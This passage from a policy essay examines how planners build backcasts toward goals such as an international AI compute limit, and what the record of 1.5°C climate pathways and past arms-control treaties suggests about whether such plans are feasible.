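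Soares was writing about research, but backcasts can have the same fault. Suppose a pathway to safe superintelligence has ten steps. Nine of them involve chips, inspectors and legislation, and each has a 95% chance. The tenth is "researchers solve alignment", with a true chance of 5%. The whole pathway then has a chance of

$$0.95^9 \times 0.05 \approx 3\%.$$

If the planners don't know how likely the tenth step, alignment, is to succeed and enter 50%, they get 32% for the whole path. If that step's true chance is 5%, the path's true chance can't exceed 5%, even if they spend years perfecting the other nine steps. Planners who want a path still have some reason to focus on those nine, since progress on inspectors is visible and examining alignment closely might end the project.

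This criticism holds only if the critic is right about which step is hard. If a researcher leaves out a sharp left turn because they don't expect one, they and the critic disagree about how AI will develop. Accusing the researcher of wishful thinking won't settle that disagreement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, is more worried about convenient assumptions. In April 2022 he argued that humanity's chance of surviving AI was close to zero, and that people who can't face such odds start planning for a world in which their plans would work. He suggested measuring progress in log-odds of survival, where going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as going from 10% to 18%, so that people could stay motivated without pretending the odds were good.

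One commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, remembers him saying that people can get away with such an assumption about once. The arithmetic supports him. Planners who assume something with a 10% chance, such as a US president who will propose a deal, are working on a tenth of the possible futures. If they also assume that China accepts and that alignment turns out to be easy, each with a 10% chance given the assumptions before it, they are down to

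$$0.1^3 = 0.1\%.$$

The plan may fit that world perfectly and be useless in the other 99.9%.

*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has held a series of dramatic, confident beliefs about technology, and that the older ones turned out to be wrong. That may be a reason to doubt his near-zero odds, but his point about piling up assumptions holds even if the real odds are much better, because the probabilities of the assumptions still multiply.

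### Preparing for unlikely openings

An unlikely path can still be worth preparing for. *Don't die with dignity* borrows a rule from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game (their "outs") rather than try to lose by less. They should then play so as to win if one of those cards comes up, knowing that it probably won't.

In numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the leading powers become willing to make a deal. If that happens, having the checking equipment ready raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Preparing is then worth

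$$0.05 \times 20 = 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

overall. Whether this is a lot depends on what else the same people could do. If they could instead improve safety testing at AI companies and gain two points, they should do that. If their next best project is worth half a point, they should build the equipment.

This defence holds even if the path is unlikely, but only if the 5% estimate is roughly right. If the deal is the best-looking of twenty paths and the planners believe it has a 25% chance, they will value the preparation at five points and wrongly choose it over the safety testing. Motivated path-finding can therefore mislead even people who say openly that their plan is a long shot.

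The calculation also leaves out harm to other paths. Commenters on *Don't die with dignity* point out that people planning for AI, unlike card players who can often calculate their outs, don't know all of theirs and may ruin some without noticing. If preparing for the deal lowered the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points in the 95% of cases where the deal never becomes possible, the overall loss would be 1.9 points, against a gain of one. Preparations could do this by convincing a rival that inspections were a pretext for spying. They can also help other paths. Inspection equipment would be worth more than one point if it also helped enforce domestic law.

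In response to the charge of convenient assumptions, the essay argues that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that someone can sensibly work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. That seems right for a person choosing a project, but a government deciding whether to stake its whole policy on the plan has to multiply together the chances of each thing going right.

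### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to estimate the chance of success before the search begins. Each planner working on the 2034 limit could write down the chance that it will be in force on time, and seal the answer. If the average estimate rises from 8% before the search to 30% after it, the planners should be able to name what they learned in between, such as the result of a successful equipment test. Having a detailed plan justifies very little of the rise. They should also list every path they considered, because a reader who knows there were twenty can have less confidence in the one they chose.

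Planners can make the estimate for each step harder to adjust by getting it from people who don't need the total to come out a certain way. For example, engineers can estimate how long the attack tests will take without being told that the schedule allows twelve months.

A second team could write a rival path that starts from the same present and explains, in equal detail, how the world reaches 2034 *without* a limit. If explaining one future raises confidence in it at the expense of the others, explaining two should presumably offset some of that effect. The second account also tests the first. If it was just as easy to write and just as convincing, the planners know that a convincing story is easy to produce and shouldn't count for much. A different path to the same limit wouldn't serve this purpose, because both teams would still be assuming success.

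Outside critics can correct the selection effect directly if they estimate the chosen path's chances without seeing the planners' figures. The planners chose that path partly because their errors happened to favour it. The critics' errors played no part in the choice, so their estimate will still be rough but won't be inflated by the selection. This works only if the critics don't share the planners' assumptions, so a government should include some critics who think the limit is a bad idea. AI Futures Project also recommends outside reviewers for scenarios. In research that Wiese and colleagues cite, people who imagined a task as an outside observer would see it were more willing to consider obstacles.

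Finally, the planners need a rule for when to stop looking for a path. They might agree that if the critics give no path at least a 10% chance after six months, the planners will report that they found none and ask the minister to choose another goal. The minister has to accept this rule in advance and pay for the work whether or not they find a path. Otherwise the planners will have good reason to keep trying new paths, or to revise their estimate of how quickly legislatures can act.

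## Net-zero and 1.5°C pathways as a warning

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Climate researchers have since worked backward from those limits to hundreds of pathways. Although global emissions kept rising, for about a decade researchers still found pathways that stayed at or very close to 1.5°C. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that this was no longer possible, in a summary that Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints.

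### From a temperature to a pathway

Peak warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, and much less on when they emit it. Researchers can therefore turn a temperature limit into a *carbon budget*, the amount people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying under the limit. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, estimated that emitting another 420 billion tonnes would leave a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.5°C. People were then emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, which would use up the budget in about ten years.

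These budgets are approximate. Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, give a range of 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes from 2016 for a likely chance of staying below 2°C, and warn that no single budget corresponds to a given temperature.

Modellers put the budget into an *integrated assessment model*, which the European research project NAVIGATE (2023) describes as a computer model that combines energy, the economy, land, water and climate. The model searches for the cheapest mix of technologies that stays within the budget. Modellers can then read off milestones, such as how much wind power the world needs by 2030, so the computer does most of the backcasting.

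### What a year of delay costs

Suppose emissions fall in a straight line from their present level \(E\) to zero over \(T\) years. They add up to \(ET/2\), so to stay within a budget \(B\) people have

$$T = \frac{2B}{E}$$

years. With the 2018 figures that is 20 years, and people have to cut 5% of the starting amount each year. If emissions stay flat for \(d\) years first, they use up \(Ed\) of the budget, which leaves

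$$T = \frac{2(B - Ed)}{E} = 20 - 2d.$$

Each year of delay therefore takes two years off the time available for the cuts. After five years of delay, ten years remain and emissions must fall twice as fast, and after ten years of delay the carbon budget is used up.

UNEP publishes a yearly report on the gap between what countries have pledged and what the temperature goals require. Its figures for the average yearly cut in all greenhouse gases show the effect of delay, until the last row:

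| UNEP edition | When the cuts happen | Cut per year for 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | From 2010, if countries had started then | 3.3% |
| 2019 | 2020 to 2030 | 7.6% |
| 2024 | Until 2035 | 7.5% |
| 2026 | 2025 to 2035 | 5.7% |

The 2024 figure is no higher than the 2019 one because UNEP gave countries until 2035 instead of 2030. The 2026 figure is lower because it is for an easier goal, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The editions also use different sets of scenarios, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. UNEP's 2026 summary gives a fairer comparison. If countries had begun in 2019, they could have kept warming within 0.1°C of the limit by cutting emissions 5.0% a year, but now they have to cut 5.7% a year for a worse result.

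The gap is misleading for the same reason. In 2035, emissions under countries' fullest pledges would exceed the new path by 16 billion tonnes. They would exceed the path in the 2025 edition, which still assumed that cuts had begun in 2020, by 25 billion. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, warns that the gap shrank "because the benchmark has worsened", not because of progress.

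### Borrowing from the future

A pathway can still stay within the carbon budget after a long delay if it assumes that people will later remove carbon dioxide from the air. If they can remove an amount \(R\) later in the century, they can emit \(B + R\) before then. In the example, five years of delay use up 210 billion tonnes. Planning to remove that much later restores the full 20 years, though temperatures may overshoot the limit in the meantime.

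The modellers relied heavily on carbon dioxide removal. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, every pathway with little or no overshoot included the removal of between 100 billion and 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. The upper figure is more than twice the carbon budget of 420 billion tonnes.

The pathways' main method of removing carbon dioxide was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the gas and pumps it underground. Anderson and Peters looked at 76 scenarios with a likely chance of staying below 2°C. In many of them, the amount removed was comparable to the remaining carbon budget. Growing the fuel would typically take one to two times the land area of India. Many scenarios had BECCS in large-scale use as early as 2030, though the world had only one large demonstration plant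 in 2016.

Anderson and Peters explain the popularity of BECCS by the way the models count costs. Modellers often assume perfect knowledge of future technology, and they give later costs less weight. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 today, and removing a tonne will cost $300 in 50 years. (Both prices are invented.) At a discount rate of 5% a year, the removal counts as only

$$\frac{300}{1.05^{50}} \approx \$26,$$

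so a program looking for the cheapest path puts off the cut and schedules the removal. The program is doing what its users asked. But they have asked it about cost, and it has no way to tell them whether anybody in 2070 will pay the $300.

Anderson and Peters call relying on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If it works, the world overshoots its goals slightly and briefly, but if it fails, temperatures rise fast and poor communities that emitted little suffer most. Anderson and Peters would still fund research on removal, but they want governments to plan as if it won't work at scale.

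Lackner (2016) replied in *The promise of negative emissions* that they had no evidence that faith in removal had delayed other action. This is a fair point about politics, since governments had plenty of other reasons to put off cuts. But even if faith in removal delayed nothing, a pathway that depends on an unproven industry is weak evidence that the goal is reachable.

### How the goal and the models adjusted to each other

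Van Beek, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating the political*, studied the work around the IPCC's 2018 report and found what they call "political calibration", a continual readjustment between modellers and policymakers in which each group made the other's work look more legitimate. This process was less deliberate than the term "motivated path-finding" suggests. Policymakers' interest gave modellers a reason to look for 1.5°C pathways, and the pathways presumably made 1.5°C easier to defend as a goal.

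Modellers faced a dilemma when the policy process required pathways they didn't think were realistic. Reporting "no solution" might have been right, but it would have been of little use to negotiators. Modellers also had to decide whether to include politically sensitive options, and how to tell a clear story without appearing to prescribe policy.

Modellers usually answer such criticism by saying that their scenarios show what a goal requires and aren't forecasts. On this view, a scenario that needs a bioenergy plantation the size of India is useful because it shows governments what they have committed to. If governments find the requirement absurd, they can drop the goal or cut emissions sooner.

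That is a good defence of the method, but it works only if the people using the pathways know what assumptions they contain. According to Anderson and Peters, policymakers and even many academics didn't understand how much carbon removal the models assumed. Some modellers also want to do more than state requirements. In *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, Peng, Iyer and colleagues call for upgrading the models to predict how societies and political systems might respond to warming.

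### The IEA's 400 milestones

The fullest list of milestones comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on energy policy. *Net Zero by 2050* (2021) sets out more than 400 milestones for the energy sector. Its pathway relies little on carbon removal, so it avoids much of Anderson and Peters's criticism. But almost half of its emission cuts in 2050 depend on technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations in 2021.

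The agency called its route "a path, not necessarily the path", which is consistent with the modellers' defence. But it also described net zero by 2050 as "narrow but still achievable", and readers can test that claim of feasibility against the milestones whose dates have passed.

The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 597 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2024, and the Global Wind Energy Council counted 117 gigawatts of new wind. More recent figures for cars and energy use come from the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026*. The coal milestone appears in Carbon Brief's coverage of the roadmap.

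| Milestone in the 2021 roadmap | Record so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 630 gigawatts of new solar a year by 2030 | 597 in 2024 | Nearly met six years early |
| 390 gigawatts of new wind a year by 2030 | 117 in 2024 | Far behind |
| Electric cars exceed 60% of sales by 2030 | Over 25% expected in 2026 | Unclear |
| Energy use in 2030 is 7% below the 2021 level | Supply grew by about 1% in 2025 | Moving the wrong way |
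| Renewables supply more energy than coal by 2026 | They have passed coal in electricity, but not in energy as a whole | Missed |
| No new oil and gas fields approved after 2021 | The US government approved the Willow oil project in Alaska in 2023 | Missed |

Progress on electric cars is hard to judge because the roadmap's summary gives their share of sales only for 2020 (about 5%) and 2030 (over 60%), with no milestone for 2026. If the share is meant to rise in a straight line, the 2026 benchmark is 38%, and the world is well behind. If it is meant to grow by the same percentage every year, the benchmark is 22%, and the world is slightly ahead.

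Solar and wind also show that beating a forecast is different from keeping to a backcast. According to UNEP, both have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Solar nearly reached the IEA's backcast figure for 2030 too, but wind reached less than a third of its figure.

Countries have done best where the new product is cheap and people want to buy it. The Energy Transitions Commission finds that fast progress is limited to sectors where the economics are already favourable. The missed milestones mostly require somebody to use less energy or leave a fuel in the ground, so meeting the solar milestone early is only weak evidence that the others will be met. Clean electricity grew quickly in 2025 but met only about 40% of the growth in energy demand. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that these emissions will fall by about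 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, and links the fall to the Iran conflict's effect on oil use.

The 2023 edition of the IEA's path still had more than 400 milestones, according to European Climate Pact's *Net Zero Roadmap*. The share of the 2050 emissions cuts that depended on technologies not yet on the market had fallen from almost half in the 2021 edition to about 35%.

Its temperature outcome got worse, however. The 2021 path had an even chance of staying within 1.5°C throughout. In the 2023 edition, warming peaked at just under 1.6°C, and in the agency's 2025 outlook it peaked at about 1.65°C around 2050. All three paths reach net zero in 2050, so a reader who checked only whether such a path still existed would have missed the increase in peak warming.

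The path also looks increasingly unlike the agency's other scenarios. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, reports that four of the five scenarios in the agency's 2026 outlook show only incremental falls in fossil fuel demand.

### Where 1.5°C stands

The Paris limit refers to an average over decades, so a single hot year doesn't break it. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) finds that the world will very likely exceed the limit within the next decade. According to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), the UNEP report also examines a path with rapid cuts from 2025, which would hold the overshoot to about 0.3°C.

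The 2026 assessments are blunter. In May, the World Meteorological Organization estimated a 75% chance that average warming for 2026 to 2030 will exceed 1.5°C, according to the Climate Centre. In June, Euronews' *World's carbon budget will be exhausted in three years* (2026) reported that the remaining budget would last about three years at current emissions. UNEP's October report concluded that the overshoot could no longer be kept below 0.1°C.

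The best path UNEP still considers available has a two-thirds chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, and about an even chance of returning it to 1.5°C by 2100. This path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but countries' new pledges would cut them by only 11–15%, even if fully carried out. The path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, more than eight years of current fossil emissions, and UNEP says it is uncertain whether this can be done. Under current policies, UNEP expects warming of up to 2.8°C by 2100.

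UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, says in PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says* that the "1.5 target is still the goal", but that the world now has to approach it from above. But Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* reports that returning to 1.5°C this century becomes increasingly difficult if warming peaks above 1.8°C.

The method also changed in 2026. The new pathways start from 2025 emissions, and modellers applied restrictions called guardrails. Rogelj explains that near-term growth in wind, solar, nuclear and hydropower, and in underground storage of carbon dioxide, has to reflect current trends and projects already planned. Studies that compare the speed a pathway needs with past growth provide a further check of this kind. Other guardrails protect food supplies and biodiversity. These restrictions made it possible that modellers would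 find no pathway, and they found none that met the original goal. It's unclear how much of that result came from the lost years and how much from the guardrails. If stricter limits would have ruled out some of the 1.5°C pathways in 2018, governments could have learned about the problem eight years earlier.

### What carries over to AI

The AI Futures Project cites the IEA's roadmap as a precedent for AI 2040, along with exercises by intelligence agencies and pandemic planners. The roadmap is a good precedent for describing a path in enough detail that others can check it. The climate record also suggests looking for problems in whatever later technology the path depends on.

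AI 2040 relies on alignment research in the way the climate models relied on carbon removal. People and AI have to finish that research during the pause. Following Anderson and Peters's advice would mean planning as if it fails, by working out what governments would do in 2040 if alignment were still unsolved and the deal were weakening. AI 2040 proposes extending the pause, but probably not by several decades, so it also needs a plan for the years after the extension.

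The rapid spread of solar panels is less encouraging for AI than it looks, because it happened when panels became cheap and millions of people wanted electricity. Hardly anyone except a government wants equipment for inspecting a rival's data centres, so planners shouldn't expect a market to deliver that milestone early.

AI has no equivalent of a carbon budget. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on peak warming whoever emits it, and scientists know roughly how many tonnes lead to 1.5°C. Nobody knows how much compute leads to a dangerous AI, and the amount falls as algorithms improve. The planners working on the 2034 limit therefore can't calculate how much harm a year of delay would do. The delay could be ruinous if a company builds superintelligence in that year, or do little harm if progress slows and the engineers use the time to finish their equipment.

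Without an equivalent of the carbon budget, AI planners would also find it harder to notice that a path is no longer achievable. UNEP could add up emissions every year, but it still took a long time to declare that warming could no longer be limited to 1.5°C without overshoot. AI planners could keep moving their target dates for even longer, so they should name in advance an observation that would make them give up the path. One might be that an AI has designed a more capable successor without human help before any inspection system works.

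Admitting late that a target is out of reach would probably do more harm in AI than in climate policy. Climate scientist Andrew Weaver told PBS that 1.5°C isn't "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage. Countries that miss the target can still aim for 1.7°C and try to come back down. If people lose control of a misaligned superintelligence, they may have no lesser target to fall back on.

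## Testing pathways against historical rates of change

UNEP did not announce that 1.5°C was out of reach until 2026. Planners might find this out sooner with a *feasibility test*, which compares the speed or scale a pathway requires with what people have achieved before. The past cases form a *reference class*, a set of similar cases that planners use to judge how likely a new one is or how fast it could happen.

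Pathways are often not compared with historical rates of change. In the 2026 Falling Walls interview *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures*, the energy researcher Jessica Jewell says that climate policy relies on scenarios that assume technologies will grow as fast as needed.

### How the test works

Suppose a pathway requires a country to use much less coal for electricity. The test has four steps:

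1. Choose a measure, such as the fall in coal power over ten years.
2. Adjust it for size. If coal power falls from 80 to 50 terawatt-hours in a country that uses 200, the fall is 30/200, or 15% of supply.
3. Find comparable past cases.
4. See where the required rate falls among them. If nearly all the past cases were slower than 15%, the planners need a good reason to expect this one to be faster.

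Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, define "feasible" as "do-able under realistic assumptions", which is stricter than "plausible". In their example, it is plausible that Anna will cross a lake if she gets a boat and learns to sail, and feasible if she already has the boat and is learning to sail. Many backcasts are only plausible by this standard, because they assume resources that the actors don't yet have.

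Jewell and Cherp borrow a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. People taking the *inside view* study the plan and its particular obstacles, as backcasters do, while those taking the *outside view* ignore these details and ask how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely to give a realistic estimate if people applied both with equal skill. More detail can even make the inside view less accurate because it makes people more confident in the story.

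Jewell and Cherp combine the two views in a *feasibility space*, a chart that plots past cases by how fast the change was and by conditions that affected its speed, such as the size of the country. Researchers add the proposed pathway to the chart. If it lies far from every past case, they return to the inside view and look for a cause that could explain the difference.

Choosing the historical cases takes judgment. If they have to resemble the new case closely, there may be only two or three, but a looser standard lets in cases that have little to do with it. Researchers also have to decide whose choices to treat as fixed. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, ask "Feasibility for whom?" A report for ministers can treat voters' resistance as a constraint, but it shouldn't call something infeasible because the ministers themselves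 won't do it.

### Coal and carbon capture

Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, looked at electricity in 105 countries and several world regions from 1960 to 2018. They focused on 43 cases in which a large electricity system cut its use of a fossil fuel by more than 5% of supply in ten years.

Fast declines happened mostly in small countries. Britain cut coal by 30% of supply between 2007 and 2017, but the United States managed 19% in its best decade, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, managed 11%. The typical pathway to 1.5°C with little overshoot required Asia to cut coal by 31% between 2020 and 2030. Of 35 such pathways, 23 had no precedent in any large system. Conditions were also harder in Asia than in the OECD. Asia's electricity demand was expected to grow by 27% over the decade, compared with 1%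 in the OECD, and its coal plants were on average 12 years old, compared with 31 in the OECD. About a third of all the pathways also needed an unprecedented fall in gas use in the Middle East and Africa.

Vinichenko and colleagues published this five years before UNEP's announcement. They claimed that the declines would need causes that had not operated before, not that the declines were impossible.

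*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) compares climate pathways with the historical record of carbon capture and storage, the technology behind much of the carbon removal in climate models. The comparison is useful because it includes plans that failed. Companies built only 12% of the capacity they planned between 1972 and 2018, a failure rate of 88%. If current plans failed at the same rate, the world could capture 0.07 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. If companies doubled their plans and the failure rate fell to 45%, as for early American nuclear plants, it could capture 0.37 billion tonnes. The median pathway for limiting warming to 1.5°C requires 0.9 billion tonnes.

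The limits for later decades came from the past growth of nuclear, wind and solar power. Only 10% of the pathways for limiting warming stayed within all the limits, and nearly all of those stored less than 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. Some of the other pathways stored about 1,400 billion.

### The surprise of solar power

The same approach would have misled planners about solar power. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, fitted S-shaped curves to the growth of both technologies. On such a curve, growth speeds up, peaks and then slows. Onshore wind's growth typically peaked at 0.8% of a country's electricity supply a year, with the middle half of countries between 0.6% and 1.1%.

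*Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' own summary for the Breakthrough Institute, reports that annual solar growth peaked at an average of 0.6% of electricity supply across countries and rarely exceeded 1.1% in a large country. Solar didn't grow faster in countries that started later, even though they could buy better and cheaper equipment. In about a quarter of the climate scenarios, solar grows by more than 3.3% of supply a year worldwide.

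In 2024, the world installed 597 gigawatts of solar. If those panels produce on average 12% of their maximum output, they generate about 630 terawatt-hours a year, or 2% of the world's roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. Three years after the study appeared, the whole world was therefore adding solar almost twice as fast as the study's fastest large countries ever had. This shows that 1.1% was not a ceiling, but 2% is still well short of 3.3%, so the study's doubts about the fastest scenarios may turn out to be right.

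It's hard to tell from a growth curve whether growth has peaked or only paused. Solar panels were also getting cheaper, so the past cases came from a period when installing them cost more. A reference class is least reliable when the main cause of the change is changing quickly.

Results also depend on the measure of growth. A technology that goes from 1% to 2% of supply in two years grows by 41% a year but adds only half a percentage point a year. In 2013 Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared the growth of low-carbon technologies in scenarios with the historical growth of older ones such as oil refineries and coal plants, measuring how large each became relative to the energy system and how many years it took. Jewell and Cherp count this study among those that reject the claim that scenarios exceed historical rates of change. Other researchers, using other measures, have supported the claim.

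### Scoring institutions

A single rate can't capture everything that might stop a pathway. Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, used 24 indicators in five groups: geophysical, economic, technological, socio-cultural and institutional. They rated each indicator as a low, medium or high concern in every decade. For example, a rise of more than 10 percentage points in wind's share of electricity in a decade is a medium concern, and a rise of more than 20 is a high one. The thresholds for nuclear power are half as large because nuclear plants are bigger and harder to copy.

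Institutional capacity was the largest concern. Many pathways assumed more effort to cut emissions than institutions could manage, and some had emissions falling rapidly in regions where capacity was low. Brutschin and colleagues also found that waiting ten years to act increased the overall level of concern.

They combine the scores with a geometric mean, which they chose to limit how far a good score in one group can offset a bad one in another. This works for an index in which high scores are good. But if low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, it does the opposite. A pathway with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3 has an ordinary average of 1.5 and a geometric mean of

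$$(1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 3)^{1/4} \approx 1.32.$$

One impossible milestone is enough to close a pathway, so planners should look at the worst score before any average.

Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, built such limits into the climate models. They capped each region's carbon price and the speed of its emissions cuts according to how effective its government was. Feasibility limits, especially the institutional ones, lowered the most ambitious pathways' chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C from about 50% to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and the assumptions. (UNEP's 2026 finding has since ruled out even the better case.) Limits on technology alone made much less difference to the cost of staying below 2°C.

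Bertram and colleagues also note that clean technology had improved faster than earlier studies expected, which kept some goals within reach after years of inaction. Solar power therefore gives good reason to doubt pessimistic forecasts about technology, but less reason to doubt pessimistic forecasts about governments. An international limit on AI would need both technology and government action, and most of its historical precedents are treaties.

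### A reference class for AI agreements

The table covers eight agreements that restricted a dangerous or harmful technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, and the two START treaties limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The EU AI Act is a law rather than a treaty, but 27 countries had to agree on how to regulate AI.

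| Agreement | Talks began | Years until in force | Years until inspection | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 56 years, still in force |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 31 years |
| START I | 1982 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 15 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 17 | 17 | 29 years, still in force |
| Montreal Protocol | 1986 | 2.1 | Countries report their own data | 37 years, still in force |
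| New START | 2009 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 15 years, but inspections stopped after 9 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2013 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2 years, until the United States left |
| EU AI Act | 2021 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2 years, still in force |

Both waiting times run from the start of talks. "Inspection" is the date when outsiders could begin checking compliance under the agreement's own rules. For the AI Act, that date is in August 2026, when the European Commission can begin enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

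Among the seven agreements with inspection, the median wait from the start of talks was 6.5 years, but the starting dates are debatable. European governments first negotiated with Iran over its nuclear programme in 2003, which would make the wait for the Iran agreement 12 years. Governments began work on a general ozone convention in 1982, which would add almost five years to the wait for the Montreal Protocol.

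The two fastest agreements with inspection had a head start. New START's inspectors could adapt methods from 15 years of START I, and international inspectors were already working in Iran. A head start doesn't always make the process fast, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency was eight years old when talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's text began, but the first inspection agreement under the treaty still took until 1972.

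The table leaves out attempts that failed:

- In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, known as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and inspection afterwards, and the plan died.
- The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without inspectors. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.
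- The United States and Russia signed START II in 1993, but it never came into force.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force.

Counting these four, seven of eleven attempts produced working inspection. The true share is probably lower, because proposals that governments dropped before the first meeting are hard to count. Kazlou and colleagues could estimate a failure rate because companies had announced their projects, but no similar register exists for treaties.

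### Placing Plan A

In AI 2040, a new American president makes the deal with China in 2029. Friedman says the scenario goes from immature prototypes to inspections and an accounting of nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years. Whether that is unusually fast depends on when the three years start.

If the three years start with the talks, only New START and the Iran deal were fast enough, and neither had to create an inspection system from nothing. The schedule looks quite ordinary if it starts when governments sign, because four of the seven agreements had inspectors at work within three years of that point (treating Iran's final agreement and the AI Act's adoption as signings). The INF Treaty took less than seven months, even though the United States had to set up a new agency for the inspections, so two governments can evidently organise inspections quickly once they have agreed.

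They would also have to reach the agreement within about a year. Two groups of negotiators in the table managed this, and both were building on an earlier agreement. New START followed START I, and the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries made a general promise to protect the ozone layer but set no limits. AI 2040 includes no similar agreement between the United States and China before 2029.

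Precedents for Plan A's required coverage are harder to find than precedents for its dates. INF inspectors counted and measured missiles at sites that each country had declared, and finished their first round in two months. Friedman says that Plan A needs declarations and retrofits for about 99% of the world's AI compute. Global coverage has usually taken much longer. West Germany, Italy and their neighbours were not covered by an inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1977. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme for years alongside its declared sites.

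Several past agreements led to a first round of inspections within three years of signing. Two completed both talks and inspection within three years, and none reached near-complete worldwide coverage in that time.

The historical record is more favorable on survival. Plan A's deal has to last about eleven years. Excluding the AI Act, which is too new, six of the remaining seven agreements stayed in force that long. If New START counts as impaired because its inspections stopped after nine years, the figure is five of seven, or 71%. The AI Futures Project gave its own deal only a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good condition. This lower figure seems reasonable because a country that broke the deal might hope to gain superintelligence, which is worth far more than the missiles a country gained by breaking the INF Treaty.

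The limit on training runs that our imaginary government wants by 2034 does only slightly better. The government's planners allowed four and a half years from the start of treaty talks to the trial of the inspection system, but only two of the seven agreements with inspection were that fast. Opening talks in January 2027 would give the government six years, which would have been enough for three of the seven.

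### Reasons to expect faster progress

Governments can act quickly after a crisis. On 21 August 2013, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors arrived 41 days after the attack. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention on reporting nuclear accidents and brought it into force in six months. An AI disaster might prompt similarly fast action.

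These cases also show that a crisis doesn't by itself produce a way to verify compliance. Syria got inspectors quickly because an inspectorate already existed, and its declaration of what it owned turned out to be incomplete. The Chernobyl convention requires countries to report accidents but not to admit inspectors. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on how to inspect for them. Plan A can't leave out the parts that are hard to verify, because verification is most of its value.

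AI could also do some of the work. It might design checking equipment, draft treaty language or search sales records for missing chips. Suppose 30% of the usual 6.5 years goes to work of this kind, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The wait falls to

$$6.5 \times \left(0.7 + \frac{0.3}{10}\right) \approx 4.7 \text{ years}.$$

Even infinitely fast AI would only shorten the process to about 4.6 years, because the rest of the time goes to bargaining, ratifying and learning to trust the inspectors. The 30% figure is invented, and AI might also shorten the bargaining, for example by working out terms that both sides prefer. But AI would also help any country that wanted to hide chips.

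A defender of Plan A could add that the test is unfair to a recommendation. Plan A's intended readers include the next president, and most of the slow agreements were slow because leaders didn't want them enough. The INF talks, for example, collapsed in 1983 and succeeded only after a new Soviet leader took over. By Jewell and Cherp's standard, a report for the president shouldn't treat the president's willingness to act as fixed. That is fair, but China's leaders, Congress and the courts still limit what an American president can do.

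### Reasons to expect slower progress

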